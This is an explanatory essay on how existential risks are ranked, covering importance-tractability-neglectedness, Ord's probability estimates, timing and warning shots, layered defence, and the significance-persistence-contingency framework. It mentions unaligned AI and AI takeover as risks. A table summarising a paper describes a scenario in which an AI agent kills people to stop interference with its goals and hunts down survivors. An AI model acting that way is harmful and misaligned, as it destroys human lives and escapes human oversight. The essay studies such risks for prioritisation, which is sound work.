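# Criteria for ranking existential risks beyond importance, tractability and neglectedness

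## How global risks are usually ranked

Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an AI system that escapes human control, extreme climate change and an asteroid impact could each do enormous harm to humanity. Money and skilled people are limited, so anyone who wants to reduce these dangers has to decide which to work on first. Researchers and philanthropists usually compare them by importance (how bad the problem is), tractability (how easily work can reduce it) and neglectedness (how little work others are doing on it). The method began as a way to choose among charitable causes in general. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, applied it to the largest risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

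### Existential and global catastrophic risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe worldwide harm, from which humanity might still recover. Covid-19 was recoverable. Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, that it may have killed more than 25 million people but was not an existential risk. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people have bad lives.

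A global catastrophe differs from an existential one in whether civilisation can recover, which the death toll alone does not settle. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, returns to this case. The war would be a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, but an existential one if advanced civilisation never re-emerged, as in another of Greaves's examples. Nobody alive just after the war could be certain which had happened, and Greaves makes the same point about a totalitarian takeover. Calling a risk existential therefore always requires a judgement about the probability of outcomes in the far future.

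### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the three criteria in May 2014 in GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas*. He wanted to choose among American policy causes, such as criminal justice reform and macroeconomic policy, rather than among extinction risks. He defined importance as the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large victory, and tractability as the prospects of winning one. His third criterion was crowdedness (the opposite of neglectedness), meaning how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals.

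Karnofsky claimed little precision for any of this. His team thought it could tell an enormously important cause from a reasonably important one, and that from a relatively unimportant one, but had limited confidence even in that. He also saw that the criteria overlap, since gaps in existing efforts are a reason to expect progress. The day after the post appeared, Robert Wiblin proposed a fourth criterion in the comments, which was confidence that one would be pushing policy in the right direction. Karnofsky agreed that this mattered, but he would use it only to choose between causes that already stood out. One answer to the question of what else belongs on the list, then, is that further criteria should only break ties.

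The formal version, which most writers now call the ITN framework, came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford. In a talk called "Prospecting for Gold", Cotton-Barratt (2016) started from marginal value, the good done by one more unit of work or money given what people are already doing. He split it into three fractions, which with money as the resource come to this:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

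The fractions on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the step is mathematically trivial but defended it, arguing that each part is easier to measure and interpret than the whole.

Suppose that solving 1 percent of a problem saves 50 lives, that increasing spending on it by 1 percent solves 0.1 percent of it, and that the world spends $10 million on it. An extra $1 million would increase spending by 10 percent, which would solve 1 percent of the problem and save 50 lives. If the world already spent $100 million, the same $1 million would increase spending by 1 percent and save five lives.

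Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on any one of them makes the product low. Cotton-Barratt's examples are spending an hour helping a single bee, which is easy and neglected but tiny in scale, and building a perpetual motion machine, which would be very valuable and is neglected but is impossible.

### Why neglectedness depends on diminishing returns

In the formula, neglectedness is one divided by the resources already devoted to a problem. Low neglectedness counts against a problem only if returns diminish, that is, if each further dollar achieves less than the one before. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) show why in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* by comparing two cases.

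With logarithmic returns, X = a log W, where X is the percentage of the problem solved and W is the work done so far. Every doubling of W therefore brings the same progress. If a doubling solves ten percentage points of the problem, going from $1 million to $2 million buys ten points for $1 million. Going from $100 million to $200 million buys the same ten points for $100 million, so the average dollar achieves a hundredth as much. Tractability, the progress made per percentage increase in resources, is the same constant in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the factor 1/W.

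If returns are linear, each million dollars might solve a tenth of a percentage point of the problem, however much has already been spent. As spending grows from $1 million to $100 million, neglectedness (1/W) falls by a factor of a hundred. But a one percent increase in resources is then a hundred times as many dollars and makes a hundred times as much progress, so tractability rises by the same factor. The two changes cancel, and an empty field has no advantage over a crowded one.

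There are reasons to expect roughly logarithmic returns. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems. Their difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly linked to the benefit of solving them. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold step in difficulty offers about the same total benefit as the last and costs about ten times as much. Multiplying total spending by a given factor therefore brings about the same gain each time. The result changes little if people don't know how hard each problem is and work on all of them in parallel. In one of his models, with a hundred problems, a fivefold rise in total investment cut the marginal return to about a quarter of its previous level, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. He warns that the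 approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and that it does not hold where one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

That warning matters for existential risks because some of the relevant fields are young. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats diminishing returns as the norm but allows that returns might increase at very small scales. It also treats neglect as a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it, not when they avoid a problem because they have correctly judged it hopeless.

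### Ord's ranking

Importance is hard to compare across most causes because it requires weighing, say, years of healthy life against economic growth. In *The Precipice*, Ord simplifies the comparison for existential catastrophes by treating them all as having a similar downside, the loss of humanity's potential, and differing in how likely they are. He therefore usually treats the importance of an existential risk as the amount it contributes to the total risk, which is close to its probability.

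The shortcut depends on a view about value. Greaves points out that some people do not think early extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they give strong priority to reducing suffering, but would probably still count a permanent global tyranny as a disaster on the largest scale. For them, two equally probable risks could differ greatly in importance. Readers can therefore rank risks by Ord's probabilities only if they at least roughly share his premise.

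The table gives Ord's figures for the three risks most relevant to what follows. The figures are historical, since Ord finished the text before Covid-19 reached Britain and America and about three years before the release of ChatGPT. "Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose aims differ from human values. Ord said each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3, and the middle column shows that range.

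| Risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Range at a factor of 3 either way | His view of the change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 | Mixed (pandemics in general) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 to 3 in 1,000 | Up |

AI and engineered pandemics could therefore change places within Ord's own margin of a factor of 3, while nuclear war would stay well below both. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found that margin surprisingly precise for such a subject and thought that even the order of magnitude might be uncertain. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, nuclear war could overtake engineered pandemics. MichaelA also could not tell whether the AI figure covers only systems that pursue their own aims or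 also systems that obey a malicious owner.

In his 2024 talk Ord declined to give new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He did say that nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was due to lapse in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. The loss of that money affects the ranking by making the problem both worse and more neglected.

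Probabilities alone do not determine how to divide a budget, so Ord proposes a principle of proportionality, under which the world should allocate resources to each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. If the budget covered only the three risks in the table, about 74 percent of the money would go to AI, 25 percent to engineered pandemics and less than 1 percent to nuclear war.

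Ord credits the idea to Cotton-Barratt, whose essay on logarithmic returns is its likely source. In it, Cotton-Barratt conjectures that when we know the benefit of solving each problem but not the difficulty, it is best to work on all of them at once, with resources in proportion to the benefits. He gives no proof and sees no easy way to analyse the case, but a special case is easy to prove. If returns are logarithmic and a is the same for every risk, an extra dollar spent on a risk of probability p achieves p × a ÷ W. The best division makes this quantity equal for every risk, since otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would achieve more. The quantity is equal only when W is proportional to p.

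In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt models work on a single problem of unknown difficulty. In his version of the three factors, tractability is the chance of eventual success divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which total effort would have to grow to reach that chance. If effort must grow a hundredfold, the divisor is 4.6, and if it must grow ten-thousandfold, 9.2, so a problem that looks a hundred times harder is still half as tractable. He concludes that tractability can seldom change the answer by more than about a factor of ten, unless the problem may be impossible or is certain to stay unsolved for a long time. A factor of ten is enough to reverse Ord's order for AI and engineered pandemics, but not to lift nuclear war above AI. The exception covers anyone who suspects that nobody can make very capable AI safe in time, so they have no reason to accept the limit.

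The principle also concerns how much the world as a whole should spend on each risk. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes this from where the next dollar should go. If a risk already receives the large share of spending it deserves, a small donor does better to give elsewhere.

A risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. The forum entry *Existential risk factor* takes the concept from Ord's book and pairs it with its opposite, the security factor, which lowers the chance. Ord's leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might kill only a small part of humanity and still leave governments too hostile to cooperate against a pandemic or restrain a dangerous technology. A ranking based only on the chance that each problem directly destroys humanity's future will therefore place such a war too low.

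### Questions the three factors leave open

MacAskill and colleagues define importance by the value of the whole world, including all downstream effects, so a perfect estimate would reflect everything relevant about a risk. In practice, estimates are much cruder. Two risks might have the same probability over the century and the same funding today. One could strike within five years, with no precursor. The other is eighty years off, and smaller disasters of the same kind will probably come first and prompt people to act. An assessor who looks up the probability and the current budget will give both risks the same scores for importance and neglectedness.

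When a risk might occur matters partly because of the work other people will do before then. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things equal, one should prioritise risks that might come early, since he expects more people to work on the later ones, with diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours concedes that it has no general way to account for future effort when scoring neglectedness. Ord uses a separate test for both timing and warning, which asks whether a risk is soon, sudden and sharp.

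The three factors also leave unstated how long a catastrophe's effects would last and how much of the outcome would have happened anyway. The answers are clear for extinction by asteroid, but much less clear for a dictatorship that might fall after a century or a technology that some other country would have built a few years later. MacAskill and colleagues devised their significance, persistence and contingency (SPC) framework for such cases, and they intend it to help estimate importance within the three-factor approach.

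## Ranking by timing and warning

In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord argues that a risk deserves more effort now if it is soon, sudden and sharp. A risk is soon if it may strike early, and sudden if the catastrophe unfolds fast once it begins. It is sharp if it is likely to come without a warning shot, meaning a smaller disaster or near miss that shows the risk is real. A risk can be sudden without being sharp. For example, an avalanche takes seconds, but people who live below a slope where small slides come down every winter know about the danger.

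### Why an early date matters

Ord gives three reasons for putting early risks ahead of later ones. First, people can't put off dealing with a risk that strikes soon, as they can with later risks. Second, later risks will probably attract more resources as humanity grows more powerful and more people recognise the danger, which makes them less neglected. Third, people can see more clearly what would help against an imminent risk. Work on a distant risk is more likely to be misdirected, which makes that risk less tractable today. Favouring risks that are "soon" is therefore largely a way of scoring neglectedness and tractability, in which the assessor counts the work that other people will do in future as well as the work they have already done.

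Cotton-Barratt worked out the argument from future labour in 2015. He assumed roughly logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution.

Suppose two risks are equally likely, one 10 years away and the other 40, and people do one unit of work a year on each. The nearer risk will have received 10 units by the time it strikes, and the distant one 40. An extra unit is therefore worth four times as much on the nearer risk (1/10 compared with 1/40). The distant risk would have to be four times as likely to deserve the same priority.

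The advantage of working on the nearer risk grows if the world becomes richer or more worried. If work on each risk starts at one unit a year and grows by 5 percent annually, the nearer risk receives about 12.6 units before it strikes and the distant one about 121, so the advantage is nearly tenfold. With linear returns the advantage would disappear, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that his models' results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

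Usually nobody knows when a risk will strike, and the same reasoning then applies to the possible dates of a single risk. If a risk is equally likely to strike in 10 years or in 40, an extra unit of work that would help in either case is worth the average of 1/10 and 1/40, which is 1/16, and four fifths of that value comes from the earlier date. Using the average date of 25 years would give 1/25 and undervalue the work by more than a third. Cotton-Barratt adds that work with a distant payoff is worth less because another catastrophe might strike first or unforeseen events might ruin long preparations.

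### How much the date changed the answer for AI

Cotton-Barratt tried the argument on AI. He compared safety work that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years later, counting from 2015. The ratio of their values has three parts:

value of early-scenario work ÷ value of late-scenario work = (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of today's work if early ÷ relevance if late) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

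Cotton-Barratt asked a handful of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The typical respondent thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but the product implies that extra work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable. The estimates varied widely. Multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150, so the result could strongly favor work on either scenario. Cotton-Barratt said that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion.

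The calculation also assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt tried the opposite extreme, in which work on a problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. If someone raises the total done so far by 1 percent, the total stays 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase is worth the same in year 10 as in year 40, so the date no longer matters. The amount of work each scenario has already received does matter, since a small field is easier to enlarge by 1 percent. The median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work aimed at the late scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work aimed at the early one.

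He expected the truth to lie between these extremes and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early AI. The argument from future labour is therefore much stronger for work that directly helps solve a problem than for work that brings in more people.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that researchers avoid early scenarios for a bad reason, which is fear of embarrassment. Someone who works on early AI because they give it a 1 percent chance has a 99 percent chance of looking foolish when it doesn't arrive. He conceded that people are also drawn to close, concrete problems, but he thought that, on balance, embarrassment had the stronger effect.

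### What to do early about distant risks

Some kinds of work on a risk that is decades away can still be worth starting early. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she worked on an unimportant part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better where to direct her effort. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

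Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. One is course setting, which means checking a field's direction and correcting it if it is wrong, since every year on the wrong course wastes effort. Self-improvement, Ord's term for training people or making an organisation less likely to collapse, also brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. Growth can compound through investment or recruitment, and Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart.

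The remaining reason is serial depth. Some research has to be done in stages, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and adding people can speed up the stages only so much. Ord was least sure of this reason. The business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

He advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and doing more of the research on specific risks after that. He allowed exceptions for early research that might show whether a risk is credible, give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, or keep a movement from losing interest because everything is too abstract. Such research is valuable mainly because it makes later work possible.

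This plan depended on the risk being decades away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance by 2040, or by 2050 among a group of leading researchers, and inferred that most of the risk lay some 25 to 35 years off. If the risk is much closer, recruitment has less time to compound and there is less to learn by waiting. The 2014 essay and the later book are therefore compatible, because in both, specific research becomes a good use of effort only once a risk is close.

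### Why sudden catastrophes are harder to stop

Speed of onset is the time between the first sign of a catastrophe and the point at which it can no longer be stopped. A short onset leaves little time to organise a response, and delay can do serious harm when damage multiplies. Suppose an outbreak has reached 100 cases and a government needs 12 days to act. By then it will face 800 cases if they double every four days, but 6,400 if they double every two.

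A model of human extinction shows how much this matters to the overall risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually rebuild. Humanity dies out only if all three fail, so the probability of extinction from a given risk is

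p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The model leaves out existential catastrophes in which humanity survives, such as a permanent tyranny.

Speed mainly affects g. Let c and e both be 10 percent, and suppose each month between the first damage and global catastrophe gives people an independent one in two chance of stopping it. With four months, g is 1/16 and the probability of extinction is 1 in 1,600. With one month, g is 1/2 and the probability is 1 in 200. With no time, g is 1 and the probability is 1 in 100, sixteen times as high as with four months, although the catastrophe is no more likely to begin.

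In this model, response starts only after some damage has occurred. Astronomers might spot an asteroid decades before it hit, and governments could use that time to deflect it, but this would count as prevention. Once a large asteroid has struck, the damage is global almost immediately, so the response layer can be weak even when the warning is long.

The paper also distinguishes catastrophes by how they grow. With leverage, damage becomes enormous in a few steps, leaving few chances to intervene. A cascade grows through many smaller steps, which usually gives people more chances to stop it. The table sets out the paper's account of four scenarios.

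| Scenario | Why prevention fails | How the damage becomes global | How it leads to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | A small group intends the harm | Cascade, through contagion | People carry the virus everywhere |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | Accident | Leverage, through a few launch decisions | Nuclear winter destroys the conditions for human life |
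| A conventional war turns nuclear | Conflict between states | Leverage | Civilisation never recovers and a later disaster finishes it off |
| An AI agent kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Nobody foresaw the danger | Leverage, through a sudden gain in ability | The agent deliberately hunts down survivors |

A cascade can still defeat the response layer if it is very fast, makes cooperation difficult, or goes unrecognised for a long time. A pathogen with a long incubation period, for example, can spread widely before anyone falls ill. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that what counts as fast depends on how quickly institutions can react, so better technology and contingency plans can make faster cascades manageable. They add that people may also deal badly with very slow problems, and the opposing view about speed starts from this point.

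The model has fairly clear implications for how to divide spending on a single risk. Halving any one of c, g and e halves p, so a funder should ask which is cheapest to halve. When onset is so fast that g is close to 1, even reducing it to one half may be extremely expensive, and the money does more good in prevention or resilience. When each layer has a reasonable chance of working and the budget is large, diminishing returns make it best to spend on all three.

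The paper does not say how to divide money between different risks, and anyone who uses its model to do so has to avoid counting suddenness twice. In the example above, the fast catastrophe deserves more effort because it is more probable. But an estimate of total probability, such as Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, should already reflect how badly a response would go. If two risks have the same total probability, the only reason to favour the more sudden one is that nearly all the useful work on it has to happen beforehand, when few people are doing it, whereas a slow disaster draws in many helpers after it has begun.

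### Why the absence of warning shots matters

Warning shots also bring in other people's labour, but before the main catastrophe begins. The forum essay *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Most Americans already had some idea that the Soviet Union had atomic and hydrogen bombs and had tested an intercontinental missile that August, but according to the official NASA history, none of this had registered deeply. Sputnik made the danger vivid, although Rawson Bennett, a US Navy rear admiral, dismissed it as a piece of iron that almost anyone could launch. A surge of government decisions and research funding followed.

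Sputnik supports the claim that a single visible event can prompt action when a series of known facts has not. It is weaker evidence about disasters, since the launch harmed nobody. The money that followed also went into catching up with a rival, and a warning shot that sets off a race could make some risks worse.

The effect on priorities follows from the same logarithmic model. Suppose a risk is 10 years away and people do one unit of work a year on it. If no warning comes, it will have received 10 units, and an extra unit today is worth 1/10. If instead a smaller disaster after five years raises the effort to ten units a year, the total becomes 5 + 50 = 55 units, and an extra unit today is worth only 1/55.

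In practice, nobody knows whether a warning will come. If there is a 50 percent chance of a warning, the extra unit of work is worth 59 percent of what it would be worth on a risk certain to give no warning. If the chance is 90 percent, it is still worth 26 percent, and more than a third of that comes from the 10 percent chance of no warning. A probable warning is therefore a reason to give a risk less priority, but a poor reason to postpone work on it. The calculation also assumes that the warning comes early enough for the new effort to help. If it came in the last year, total work would be only 19 units.

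### When the date is too near

The argument for prioritizing early risks is weaker when hardly any time is left. Taken literally, the formula 1/x makes an extra unit of work ten times as valuable on a risk one year away as on one 10 years away, because so little work will have gone into the nearer risk. But the extra unit may achieve nothing if nobody can finish the research or put it to use within a year, in which case the risk would be very neglected but have a tractability close to zero.

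This can reverse the ranking even over longer periods. In the earlier example, the risk 10 years away had a fourfold advantage over the one 40 years away. Suppose a research project has a one in five chance of finishing in time for the nearer risk and is certain to finish in time for the distant one. The advantage falls to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the project does slightly more good if it addresses the distant risk. Ord gave serial depth as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to give up on some projects when the deadline is close.

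Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, makes a similar objection about AI. It compares worlds in which AI systems can carry out all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The note accepts that the 2027 scenario is the most neglected and probably carries the greatest risk of AI taking control from humans, but argues that a later date gives people more time to understand the problem and to accumulate money and staff. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold.

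Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that follows is likely to go well. In the same note, Forethought's two estimators judged that the future would be 29 percent and 54 percent more valuable if full automation came in 2035 instead of 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Both estimators stressed that these figures were fragile and said that estimating them on another day could have changed the order of the cases.

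They found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once would meet that threshold. They considered funders less likely to meet it, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully before the end of 2027. An early date can therefore make an expert's time more valuable while leaving too little time for a large donation to have much effect.

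## Ranking by persistence and contingency

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill judges the long-term importance of an event by its significance, persistence and contingency. He illustrates these criteria with the extinction of the glyptodonts, armoured relatives of the armadillo that human hunters wiped out about 12,000 years ago. The significance of the extinction is how much worse the world is, at any one time, without glyptodonts. This includes the loss of the species itself, the loss to people who could have used the meat or shells, and the effect on their ecosystems. Its persistence is how long the loss lasts, which may be until the end of the universe. Its contingency depends on whether it would have happened anyway. MacAskill guesses that it would, because if those hunters had spared the last animals, another group would probably have killed them later.

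MacAskill's three quantities are significance, persistence and contingency. The extinction of the glyptodonts is about as persistent as anything can be, but it was probably not very contingent. The existence of *Jane Eyre* is very contingent, since nobody else would have written that novel if Charlotte Brontë hadn't. Unlike Ord's timing criteria, which mostly concern when to work on a risk, these quantities concern how much is at stake.

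### Definitions and a worked example

In their technical report, MacAskill and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. They take some feature of the world, which can be as large as the existence of civilisation or as small as the use of QWERTY keyboards, and an event that affects it. T is how long the feature lasts if the event happens, and V is the total value it contributes in that time, which is negative for a bad feature. ΔT and ΔV are the differences the event makes to T and V, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

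significance = ΔV ÷ ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT ÷ T

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency cancels ΔT and T, leaving ΔV, the value the event adds. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

The report's own example has four periods, and the feature would be worth more in each period than in the one before.

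| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the feature is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present with the event? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the event, the feature lasts four periods, so persistence is 4. Two of the four are due to the event, so contingency is 1/2. Those two periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9, so significance, their average, is 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the same result as adding the values for periods 1 and 4 directly.

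Significance here is the average value over the added periods only. The feature's average value is 15/4 over all four periods and 3 over the two periods when it would have existed anyway. Using 15/4 as the significance would put the event's value at 7.5 instead of 9, and using 3 would put it at 6. MacAskill and colleagues allow such figures as rough approximations, because they expect some events to differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

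Persistence times contingency equals ΔT, the time the event adds. So if an event only brings an outcome forward, the product doesn't depend on how long the outcome lasts. Suppose other hunters would have killed the last glyptodonts 200 years later. The first hunters then added 200 years without glyptodonts, whether the species stays extinct for another century or forever.

Jakob's forum post *Visualizations of the significance* (2022) applies this to a choice between two equally good and permanent improvements. By default, improvement A would arrive one step from now and improvement B two steps from now. Introducing A today brings it forward by one step, and introducing B today brings it forward by two, so B is the better choice. Jakob concedes that someone could introduce A today and B tomorrow, so the comparison only works for a person who can introduce just one of them.

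Persistence matters a great deal when the alternative is that the feature disappears for good. Suppose civilisation faces a single 10 percent risk of extinction today and will otherwise last 1,000,000 years, all equally valuable. Its expected duration, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, is 900,000 years. A programme that removes the risk raises this to 1,000,000. Persistence is then 1,000,000 years, contingency is 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1, and significance is the value of one year, so the programme is worth 100,000 years of civilisation. If civilisation would otherwise last only 500,000 years, contingency would still be 0.1 but the programme would be worth half as much.

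### Averages that cannot be multiplied

The survival example uses expected durations because no single outcome has a contingency of 0.1. Either the catastrophe was coming and the programme saved the whole future, or it was not and the programme changed nothing. In the second case, ΔV and ΔT are both zero, so significance is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

MacAskill and colleagues give two ways to deal with uncertainty. An assessor can work out ΔV for each possible outcome and then take the average. Or the assessor can put expected values into the definitions from the start, so that contingency, for example, is the change in expected duration divided by expected duration. Both methods give the right answer, but they think the second will often be more convenient. It is a mistake to estimate average significance, average persistence and average contingency separately and then multiply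 them.

Multiplying average persistence by average contingency can give a very inaccurate estimate of expected harm. Suppose a coup installs a dictatorship that does one unit of harm a year, and an assessor thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, the regime lasts 1,000 years, but a similar one would have ruled for 900 of those years anyway, so contingency is 0.1 and the coup adds 100 units of harm. In the second, the regime lasts 10 years and would not have existed otherwise, so contingency is 1 and the coup adds 10 units. The expected added harm is 55 units. But average persistence is 505 years and average contingency is 0.55, so multiplying them gives about 278 units, about five times the correct figure.

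If the contingencies are swapped, so that the 1,000-year regime is the one that would not otherwise have existed, the expected harm is 500.5 units. The averages stay the same, so multiplying them now gives little more than half the true figure.

The direction of the error depends on why some things last. *What We Owe the Future* borrows an idea from evolutionary biology. If a society can settle into any of several stable states, an early event may decide which one, and the result can be both lasting and contingent. If there is only one stable state, whatever suits it will last but would have come about eventually anyway. MacAskill adds that contingency can be high even then, if the society would otherwise take a very long time to reach that state.

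### Probability as a fourth factor

The definitions work best when an event only makes a feature last longer, and less well when it improves the feature without prolonging it. A reform that made every year of civilisation 1 percent more valuable would add no years, so ΔT would be zero and ΔV ÷ ΔT would be undefined. An assessor could avoid this by treating the improvement, instead of civilisation, as the feature.

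MacAskill and colleagues also sketch an alternative version that avoids the problem. Significance becomes V ÷ T, the feature's average value over its whole duration given the event. Persistence is still T. Only contingency, which becomes ΔV ÷ V, depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the four-period example, significance is 15/4, persistence is 4 and contingency is 9/15, so the product is again 9. The reform that improves every year by 1 percent has a contingency of just under 0.01.

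The drawback is that contingency becomes harder to estimate, because it has to cover every way the event changes the feature's value. For small changes, though, contingency is the sum of the percentage changes in the other factors.

The alternative version can also treat the probability that the feature exists at all as a factor of its own. Significance and persistence then describe the feature on the assumption that it exists, and the formula becomes:

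value added = significance × persistence × probability × contingency

Suppose civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving the coming century and, if it survives, will last a million years at one unit of value a year. A project that raises the chance to 81 percent increases it by 1.25 percent in relative terms, so contingency is 0.0125 and the project adds 1 × 1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.0125 = 10,000 units. An earlier version of the technical report mistakenly left the probability factor (0.8 here) out of the product. That omission would overstate the gain by a quarter in this example, and a hundredfold for a feature with only a 1 percent chance of existing.

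This version suits existential risks better than the basic one, because people who disagree about a risk often agree about one of these quantities but not another. Two assessors might both expect a surviving civilisation to last a million years but differ about its chance of surviving. The basic version would hide their disagreement inside a single figure for expected duration. MacAskill and colleagues do not say which version decision-makers should use, and they allow that some decisions may need a different framework.

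### A way to estimate importance

MacAskill and colleagues measure the importance of progress on a problem by its effect on the value of the whole world, which nobody can estimate directly. They propose dividing the world's value into features, multiplying significance, persistence and contingency for each feature the progress would affect, and adding up the results.

For example, suppose a small step towards preventing nuclear war affects two features of the world. The first is the existence of civilisation, which is worth one unit a year and is expected to last a million years. The step extends this expected duration by one part in 100,000, which adds 1 × 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 units. The second is the world's freedom from the ruin of a survivable nuclear war, which is worth half a unit a year and is expected to last 100 years. The step extends this by 1 percent, which adds 0.5 × 100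 × 0.01 = 0.5 units. The total importance is 10.5 units. An assessor who is sure that nuclear war could not end civilisation would get only 0.5, so a disagreement about one part in 100,000 changes the answer by a factor of 21.

The sum is correct only if the features contribute to the world's value independently, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that a list of such features may often be hard to find. Democratic government, for instance, has value only while civilisation exists. If the figure for civilisation already includes the benefits of democracy, adding a separate figure for democracy counts those benefits twice.

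The SPC framework therefore refines one of the three standard factors and doesn't replace any of them. Contingency can look like neglectedness because both involve what happens without the extra work. Neglectedness measures the work people are already putting in, while contingency measures how much longer the feature lasts because of the progress. If an assessor lowers a problem's contingency score because other people would solve it soon, and then lowers its neglectedness score because of the same people, the assessor counts one fact twice.

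### Ord's kinds of change

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord considers humanity's future as a whole instead of dividing it into features. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He assumes value can be roughly measured and assigned to particular times, and does not discount benefits for coming later. He asks how much the area grows if someone shifts or stretches the curve slightly.

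An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so everything happens a little earlier. A speed-up compresses it horizontally, so progress runs permanently faster. A gain raises it by a fixed amount, and an enhancement stretches it upwards by a fixed proportion.

The table gives his formulas for small changes, where N is the value of humanity per year now, A is the average value per year over the future, L is the value per year at the end and D is the duration in years. The last column applies them to an invented future with N = 1, A = 10, L = 12 and D = 1,000,000. Each change is one part in a million, with d = 1 year, f = 0.000001 and g = 0.000001 units a year.

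| Change | Effect on the future | Value added | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | Everything comes d years earlier | (L − N) × d | +11 |
| Advancement, end date also moves | The same, but humanity ends d years earlier | −N × d | −1 |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | Progress is faster by a fraction f | (L − A) × f × D | +2 |
| Speed-up, end date also moves | The same, but humanity ends sooner in proportion | −A × f × D | −10 |
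| Gain | Every year is better by g units | g × D | +1 |
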